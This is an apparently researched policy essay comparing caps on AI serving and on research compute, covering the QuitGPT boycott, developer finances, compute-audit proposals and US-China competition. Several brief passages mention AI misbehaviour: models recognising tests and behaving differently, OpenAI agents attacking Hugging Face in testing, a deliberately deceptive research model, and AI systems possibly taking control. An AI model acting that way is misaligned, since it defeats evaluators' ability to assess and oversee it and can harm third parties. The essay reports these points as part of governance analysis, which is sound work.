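OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions for $20 a month in 2023, and people worried about AI soon argued online about whether to buy one. Some thought it wrong to pay a company to do something they feared. Others replied that $20 was too little to matter, or that OpenAI could always sell more shares if it needed money. The best answer was that a subscription matters more as evidence that people will pay than as cash. Investors would lose interest if hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and none paid.

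Advocates of an international pause have mostly targeted training rather than sales, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft agreement. The largest boycott so far, QuitGPT, had a different purpose. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. It grew after OpenAI made a deal with the US military.

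Estimates of the boycott's size vary widely, and nobody has verified them. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges to cancel. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, gives the organisers' claim of more than 1.5 million people, but that figure includes people who only shared messages about the boycott. *Raving Against the Machine* later put the number of cancelled subscriptions at over four million.

Even four million cancellations at $20 a month would have cost OpenAI $960 million a year, less than 3 percent of the revenue it expected for 2026. The loss was probably much smaller, because more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. If the people who left were typical users, it was less than $100 million a year.

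Much of that money also stayed in the industry. The campaign tells people to move to other chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, and a Guardian article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same advice. Many chose Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (2026). Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude may change which company leads, but does little to slow the field. A cap on every developer's serving would be closer to a boycott in which customers could not switch to another developer.

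### How much research does a dollar of revenue buy?

An estimate from the online debates in late 2025 is that each extra dollar of yearly revenue from customers leads a developer to spend an extra 35 cents to $1.40. This assumes that the dollar adds $7 to the developer's value, as at a typical young company, and that developers raise and spend money equal to 5 to 20 percent of their value.

The accounts that have appeared since allow a rough check.

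| | Extra revenue ($ billion) | Extra research spending ($ billion) | Research per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 9.4 | 11.4 | $1.21 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 15.1 | 4.7–9.3 | $0.31–0.61 |

These results are close to the estimate partly by luck, because the estimate covers all spending out of new capital, while the table covers only research spending, from any source. The table also cannot show that revenue caused the research, since both companies also had investors' money to spend.

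The true effect of a small loss of revenue is probably close to zero. If Anthropic had gone into its share sale with $1 billion less in yearly revenue, and investors had valued it at the same multiple of revenue, it would have had to give new shareholders 8.0 percent of the company instead of 7.9 percent to raise the same amount. It would be unlikely to cancel an experiment because of that difference.

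The multiple is also unstable. Moran, a journalist who covered the listing, reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, after selling for $83 the day before. The company's value rose from 22 to about 29 times its yearly revenue, with no change in revenue.

A permanent cap differs because it would also remove the growth that investors are paying for. The argument for depriving research of money is therefore much stronger for a cap that investors expect to last than for one person's subscription.

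The same estimate also covers how much a subscriber should give to AI safety charities to offset the harm. The average is 87 cents per dollar spent on AI, but the median is 6 cents, because a few unlikely scenarios raise the average. Both numbers depend on a guess that 10 to 100 times today's spending on AI safety would cancel out the danger, and on an assumption that frontier developers would spend $66 billion in 2026. OpenAI alone now expects to spend about $80 billion, so each customer's dollar is a smaller share of the total than in the estimate.

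### Revenue also pays for safety work

A developer with less money would have less to spend on safety. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If that week was typical, that share was worth roughly $700 million a year at the pace of early 2026. The estimate from the online debates put the whole AI safety community's spending at $30 million to $100 million a year, so outside donors could not easily replace what Anthropic might cut. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate its safety practices from inside the company.

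People who want less research can answer that Anthropic spends about $16 on computing for other research for every $1 it spends on computing for safety research. If it cut both by the same percentage, it would give up far more of the work they consider dangerous than safety work.

But proportional cuts would not increase the amount of safety work a developer finishes before it builds a dangerous system. Suppose building such a system takes another $100 billion of research, and a developer spends $50 billion a year, 6 percent of it on safety. The developer builds the system in two years, having spent $6 billion on safety. If a cap halves its budget, it takes four years and still spends only $6 billion on safety.

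The safety benefit of a delay comes from work that serving revenue does not fund. If lower revenue meant that a dangerous system arrived in four years instead of two, outside researchers with $100 million a year would spend $400 million before it arrived instead of $200 million, and lawmakers would have two more years to act. Some safety work, such as learning from accidents, also needs time more than money. Lower serving revenue therefore appeals more to people who expect governments and universities to solve the safety problem than to people who expect developers to solve it.

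### Would a developer short of money take more risks?

A developer might cut safety first, rather than cutting everything equally as the example assumes. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic tells investors safety work is expensive, has unclear returns, and competes with computing power and talent for limited funds. Anthropic also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A company that needed a better model quickly to survive would therefore have a clear reason to cut safety work.

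Debt can make this worse. Suppose a cap leaves Alder, the invented developer, with $10 billion of debts and a business worth only $8 billion. If Alder tests its next model carefully, the business stays at $8 billion and the lenders get all of it. If Alder releases the model early, the business has a 20 percent chance of being worth $30 billion and an 80 percent chance of an accident that leaves it worth $1 billion. Early release lowers the expected value to $6.8 billion, but Alder's shareholders would prefer it because they get $20 billion if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails.

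Economists call this risk-shifting. Anthropic's large savings keep it far from that position today, but its long computing contracts could put it there if a lasting cap froze its revenue.

But developers have also weakened their safety promises while they had plenty of money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised to hold back models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the same month it raised $30 billion.

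A shortage of cash cannot explain that decision, so more revenue evidently does not guarantee caution. But less revenue would not necessarily help. If competition was the cause, a cap on serving would not remove it, because rivals could keep training better models. The cap would also put developers under financial pressure.

### What customers find, and the power they have

Developers also learn about their models' faults from users. The New Republic quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. Testing before release is an imperfect substitute, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

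Rare faults usually appear only after a lot of use. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion conversations on average, a developer that serves a billion conversations has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With half as many conversations, the chance falls to 39 percent. The developer could wait longer, but it might replace the model before the fault appeared.

A cap on serving would only modestly reduce the number of faults customers find, because half the present use would still expose most common ones. The New Republic objects to relying on customers to find faults at all, and wants federal law to specify which safety tests a developer must complete before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so the company did not need customers to discover that problem, and a cap on serving would not have prevented it.

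Customers have some power over a developer because they can leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a cap limited what developers could earn from the public, government contracts would matter more to them, especially if lawmakers exempted military use. Governments often keep the details of military contracts secret, and people who object to a contract cannot cancel it the way they can cancel a ChatGPT subscription.

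A stock-market listing gives outsiders another kind of influence, because the company must publish its accounts. Most of what the public knows about how Anthropic pays for research comes from its filing. Shareholders have little say beyond that, because the founders' special share always outvotes them. They can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise new capital.

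Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

Customers and investors may also use their power to demand faster development. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, and The New Republic expects the company's new shareholders to insist on growth. A government might be more patient, but probably not if it believed it was in an arms race.

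### A delay that might come too late

Losing revenue might only postpone dangerous research. People who want to cut funding for this research could accept that, because they are asking for a delay, but the timing of the delay is a problem for their argument.

Under a cap on serving alone, Anthropic would at first have more chips for research than it does now. Even with no serving revenue, its savings would last until about 2029. If Amodei is right that the next 6 to 12 months are already dangerous, such a cap could speed up research in the worst period and slow it afterwards. The argument that lower serving revenue improves safety is stronger if the greatest danger comes in the 2030s.

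Some people also hope that a collapse in AI investment would buy time. It would cut funding for new data centres faster than a cap would, because frightened investors would stop investing at once, whereas a cap would leave suppliers with a reason to support their customers. But existing chips would keep running, and developers would still know how to build the models they had already trained.

The remaining companies could also buy the failed companies' assets. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, buyers bought fibre-optic networks for a small fraction of their construction cost, and internet traffic kept growing. A company with cash, such as Google, could expand cheaply in the same way after an AI crash.

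### Anthropic's case for commercial success

Anthropic has argued since its early years that a company must build advanced AI to make AI safer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting where Anthropic researchers planned to train a deceptive model to see whether known techniques could remove the deception. Results from a weak model may not apply to a strong one, so this kind of work needs models near the frontier, which now cost billions of dollars.

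The other part of the case is influence over other companies. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which they copy Anthropic's safety practices. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after it came out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains one way this happens. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

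He thinks this works best for the leading company, which is why he links commercial success to safety. In 2025 he told Big Technology, in *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he hoped Anthropic's size would help it influence the industry.

Anthropic also expects safety to help it sell. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic presents its mission in its filing as a competitive advantage that attracts talented employees, but also warns that competition could push the company away from that mission.

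Critics reply that this reasoning helps drive the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the contest for customers and investors that creates those incentives. If every developer believes it must lead to make AI safe, each has a reason to go faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* notes that Anthropic released what it called its most powerful model ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

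Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and in an earlier essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The clearest case is from 2022, when Anthropic finished its first version of Claude and decided not to release it. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME judges that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei's supporters can take the episode as evidence that a small company cannot slow the others by holding back. But Anthropic soon joined the race, and by 2026 its customers were paying it tens of billions of dollars a year, which helped it compete.

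Rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices, so it does have influence, but they may copy only the cheap ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that OpenAI then promised the same. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, about 0.25% of its revenue run rate. Slowing research would cost far more, and Amodei's September plan left that step to industry-wide coordination.

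The American Conservative objects to the plan for the opposite reason, arguing that the regulation Amodei wants would create a cartel of established companies and crush newcomers. If so, slower research could make Anthropic richer, and serving revenue would be a poor measure of how fast the field was advancing.

### Slowing everyone or changing who leads

A cap on every developer would probably hurt Anthropic more than Google or Meta, which can draw on advertising revenue. If Anthropic is the most careful of them, as some people believe, the benefit of slower research has to outweigh the harm of helping less careful companies catch up. People who trust none of these companies have less reason to care which one leads.

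The gap between developers also matters. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on extra testing without losing first place. If a cap cut its income more than the rival's and reduced the lead to two months, it would have less time for testing, even though both companies were moving more slowly.

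## Would limiting research compute instead slow the frontier and spare users?

A limit on research compute would slow frontier research directly and leave developers with more chips for their customers. Users would get more AI at lower prices but wait longer for better models. Developers' revenue could rise or fall, depending on whether the extra sales made up for the lower prices.

Most current proposals for slowing AI would limit research compute. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. A company that held back alone would lose ground to its rivals, so most of the proposals call for a law or a treaty.

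### Moving chips from research to customers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a plan of this kind in November 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers first to publish audited figures on how they use their chips, and then to move many of the chips from capabilities research to serving and safety work. Capabilities research means any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. An example developer would change its use of computing power like this:

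| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Real developers differ from this example. OpenAI probably already devotes about half of its chips to serving, so it would have fewer to reassign.

To produce such figures, a developer would record every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which model and data it used. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

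They worry most that a company could do research on chips it leaves out of its records, or label capabilities research as something else. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent for capabilities research.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that rules that never mention computing power would need similar audits. A company could break almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

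An earlier proposal from the same group is nearly the reverse of an inference cap. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government could require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside users and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a developer that used it to build better models would be giving its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether each project was really about safety.

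If a developer could not find enough customers, a maximum on research compute would still let it leave chips idle or order fewer. With a minimum on serving compute, it might have to cut its prices until somebody used the chips.

### Why the delay might be about a year

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster. The estimate is rough, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so they say governments should use it to set up stricter and more lasting rules.

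Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Dean and Larsen put the share of computing power that contributes to capabilities at 66 percent without a limit, which is slightly higher than in the table, apparently because developers also train on some of what they serve to customers. A 15 percent cap would cut this to less than a quarter of its former size. Developers' total computing power roughly triples each year, according to Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. Research compute would then return to its old level after

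ln(66/15) / ln(3) ≈ 1.35 years

or about 16 months. The delay to research would probably be shorter, because developers would keep their researchers and everything they had already learned. But if AI agents do much of the research, cutting their computing power also cuts the workforce, which would lengthen the delay.

The result depends on how fast developers add chips. If total computing power doubled each year instead of tripling, research compute would take more than two years to recover. If auditors missed 6 percent of it, as in the example above, recovery would take about a year. The estimate also assumes that the cap starts before the explosion, and a cap that came a year late might cause very little delay.

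A cap set as a share of computing power lets research grow with the number of chips. If Anthropic could use 15 percent of the chips in its five largest contracts for capabilities research, it would spend about $15 billion a year on that research once the contracts were fully delivered. That is a little over half of its rate of spending on research and internal use in the third quarter of 2026. A freeze on serving alone would leave about $92 billion a year from the same contracts for research and internal work.

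A share cap would also make customers more valuable to a developer that wants to expand its research. For each chip it added to capabilities research, the developer would need between five and six more for other work, and serving customers is the easiest way to pay for those. Google, which has many customers, could expand its research more easily than Safe Superintelligence, which has none. Lawmakers would also have to decide which chips to count. If Google could include the ones that rank search results, its allowance for research would be much larger.

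### Limits on the number of operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, would instead limit the size of each training run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, a developer would need approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10^22 operations. The treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, and all training above 10^24.

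These limits are far below current practice. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations. Half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of that year, running at 35 percent of its theoretical maximum speed, could do 10^24 operations in about half an hour.

Developers could keep selling the models they had already trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to preserve access to current applications, and would have inspectors check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The restrictions could last for decades. MIRI would also restrict research into better training methods, because a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model without exceeding the compute limits.

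The lower threshold for further training makes sense because it can greatly improve a model with little computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional training in reasoning and more time to work through each problem. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training used little computation compared with the original run.

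In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 operations for training an AI system and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but half of OpenAI's chips could reach it in about three weeks. Developers would also have to report systems that exceed 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 operations a second when running, which is the speed of about 500 H100s at full capacity.

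Aguirre would enforce these limits partly through the chips. A chip could do a fixed amount of computation and then stop until it received a new licence from a regulator. This would work for both research and serving, and a regulator could use it to create either of the caps compared here by setting a total quota.

### Research that runs on inference

How much an inference cap affects research depends heavily on whether it covers the company's own inference, such as that used for reinforcement learning and for AI agents that write code or run experiments.

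Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has 100,000 chips. It uses 30,000 to serve customers, 40,000 for inference in its research and 30,000 for other training computations. A cap of 15,000 chips on serving would free 15,000 for research. Under a cap of 35,000 on all inference, Alder would have to cut its research inference from 40,000 chips to 5,000 to keep serving all its customers. Even if it stopped serving customers entirely, it would have to cut research inference to 35,000 chips.

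When chips were short, Anthropic mostly limited its customers before its researchers. A cap on all inference could therefore reduce research directly and still leave users with the larger loss. Larsen and Dean avoid this problem by classifying inference by purpose. They count reinforcement learning attempts and internal coding agents as capabilities research if the work makes models more capable.

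A limit on training alone would instead leave the running of models unrestricted. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the growing use of computation to run models, rather than to train them, may be undermining rules based on training. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could run an existing model for longer on each problem or run thousands of copies at once. If those copies worked on building better AI, only the treaty's separate restrictions on research would forbid it. Aguirre's speed limit would apply to the copies if regulators counted them as one system.

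Compute used for serving can also support research. A customer might use Claude to develop a competing model, or a developer at its research limit might pay another company to run experiments. Auditors could not detect the first from Anthropic's chip records alone, or the second from those of the developer that paid for the experiments.

Lifland and colleagues describe one option in which a developer could automate its research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could then use a more capable model than the developer's own research agents. The rule would not directly reduce the developer's sales, but auditors would have to find out what employees were using each model for.

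### More customers at lower prices

If the example developer increased serving from 19 to 51 percent of its computing power, it could sell about 2.7 times as much. Under the price and quantity model used earlier for an inference cap, its revenue would rise by 64 percent at a price elasticity of 2, rise by 10 percent at 1.11, and stay the same at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price would fall by 86 percent and revenue would fall by 63 percent. The total cost of its chips would barely change, because the developer would be using the same chips for different work.

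The published estimates suggest that the elasticity of demand for the whole industry is below one in the short run, so a sudden shift of compute to serving could reduce developers' income. But demand has been growing quickly. Anthropic's serving costs more than doubled in the year to mid-2026, and it still had more customers than it could serve. If the shift took a year or more, developers could probably sell most of the extra service without prices collapsing, because a 2.7-fold increase is only a little more than that year's growth.

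Later revenue is less certain. Dwarkesh writes that developers would rather not give more of their computing power to inference, because doing so would suggest that progress had stalled and that they had become ordinary cloud companies. Investors might be more forgiving if a law forced every developer to make the change, but they would still have to lower their forecasts, since much of the growth they expect depends on better models.

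Dwarkesh also notes that a developer's profit margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. A worldwide freeze could preserve the leader's advantage for years and let it earn more from each model. A limit only in the United States would give developers elsewhere time to catch up. Mint's *How Chinese AI models could upend Anthropic, OpenAI, and Nvidia* reports that cheap Chinese models already threaten the two companies' pricing power for work that does not need the best model.

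The investment company Invesco is fairly optimistic about sales under a slowdown. Its *Are we slowing down AI progress?* argues that current models are useful enough for adoption to keep growing, especially as copying makes today's best capabilities cheaper. Invesco also doubts that developers will slow down much, so its optimism partly assumes a mild slowdown.

MIRI's treaty would be a harsher test. If Anthropic had done no research in the first half of 2026, earned the same revenue and returned its research chips, it would have made an operating profit of $5 billion to $11 billion instead of a loss of $693 million. But it could not return most of the chips it has since ordered, and from late 2027 the bills for them will exceed its present revenue. To pay them, it would have to sell much more access to its existing models.

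MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, so the cost of running existing models could fall more slowly. Users would keep the models they have, but using them might not get much cheaper.

Aguirre would allow much larger models than MIRI would and leave most ordinary serving alone. His plan could still reduce companies' income, because it would make them liable for harm caused by systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own, even if nobody had been careless. Coding agents, which bring in much of Anthropic's revenue, come close to this description. Companies would have to either prove that such products were safe enough for an exemption or include possible damages in the price.

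Slower progress hurts users too. IFP mentions delayed medical cures and lower economic growth. A research limit does more to protect the service people have now than the improvements they might have had in three years.

### Money and chips ready for a surge

A research limit could leave developers with money they are not allowed to spend on research. Alder, for example, spends $9 billion a year on research and loses $5 billion. If a law limited its research spending to $3 billion and Alder could cancel the chips it no longer needed, it would earn a $1 billion profit.

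After three years, Alder would have saved $3 billion, and its investors would still have the $15 billion they would otherwise have spent covering its losses. If the limit then ended, both sums could go into research at once.

If Alder could not cancel the chips, it would save money only by selling enough extra service to pay for them. But the chips would still be available for research. A developer that had cut capabilities research to 15 percent of its computing power could return to 66 percent within weeks, more than quadrupling its research compute. Users would then lose much of the capacity they had gained, except where long contracts protected them.

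The same problem affects Plan A, the AI Futures Project's longer-term proposal. Under it, the United States and China would pause improvements in AI software but keep building up computing power, partly to help make AI safer. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the added computing power would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement broke down. A temporary research limit should therefore include a plan for lifting it gradually.

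The surge might be smaller than Alder's accounts suggest. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that AI progress attracts investment and talented people. If models stopped improving, some investors and researchers would leave, and developers would order fewer chips. This effect would be weaker if the limit had a known end date, because investors could wait until then.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes combining flexible limits on research compute with a tax on deployment that depends on what a model can do. The tax would leave developers with less money to save for a surge, but users would bear some of the cost.

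Anthropic recently voluntarily postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic can use their results when the large run begins. Six weeks is too short to show whether customers or investors would tolerate a lasting limit.

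### Chinese developers and lost sales

MIRI's treaty report estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In December 2026, ChinaTalk was more hopeful about a partial slowdown, estimating that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely.

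Besides distilling models, Chinese developers can also wait until a method has worked elsewhere, or buy training data a few months later for perhaps a tenth of its original price. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new models and methods to copy, so they would probably slow down too, though by less.

ChinaTalk expects limits on research inputs, such as computing power or automated researchers, to take away a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. It cites an estimate that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If both now use 66 percent of it for capabilities research and the Americans cut their share to 15 percent, the Americans would still have about 3.6 times as much research compute.

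Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, but puts its advantage in computing power at nine to one. By the same calculation, the advantage in research compute would shrink to about two to one. That leaves little margin for chip smuggling or for Chinese companies pooling their chips, both of which Parrack considers.

The second possibility is that developers continue research but wait longer to release each new model. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to copy. But the developers' own researchers could still use the unreleased models, so long delays would affect customers and income more than research, much like a cap on serving.

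ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American developers revenue, but says that revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. A company that would have paid for a better Claude in 2027 may just keep paying for the current one, in which case no developer would get the extra revenue.

Anthropic would have to grow by roughly 70 percent a year to get from a run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 to its target of about $195 billion in revenue in 2028. If a slowdown put it six months behind that path, its 2028 revenue would be about $45 billion, or 23 percent, lower. This rough estimate assumes that all growth depends on new models. The loss would be smaller if customers found more uses for existing models, or if Anthropic sold the capacity it no longer used for research.

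The smaller Chinese developers might suffer more than their American competitors. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. That would be harder with less to copy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have other income, though Tencent's president has said that the chip shortage will slow the training of its models.

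A serving cap in the United States alone would help Chinese developers sooner than a research limit would, because American customers who could not get enough service would have an immediate reason to switch. A research limit would leave American developers with more capacity to keep those customers.

### Capping serving, research or both

Capping research and serving together would prevent developers from moving chips between the two. They would have to use surplus chips for permitted safety work, leave them idle or try to get out of their contracts. Limited service could still keep prices high. If developers received their serving quotas for free and could cancel unneeded chips, they might save more money for a later surge than under either cap alone. Auctioning the quotas would take away much of that money.

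The comparison below assumes lasting limits on total computing power that apply to every developer, with free quotas for serving.

| Design | Frontier research | Users | Developers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving capped | Gains chips at first; shrinks later if income and outside capital fall short | Less service at higher prices; new models keep arriving | Close to its level without a cap if elasticity is near one; lower if customers find alternatives |
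| Research capped | Slows at once; may surge if the limit ends | More service at lower prices; better models arrive later | More sales at lower prices; growth depends on new uses for existing models |
| Both capped | Slows at once; cannot use chips freed from serving | Less service at higher prices; better models arrive later | Higher prices may support revenue, but developers may have to pay for idle chips |
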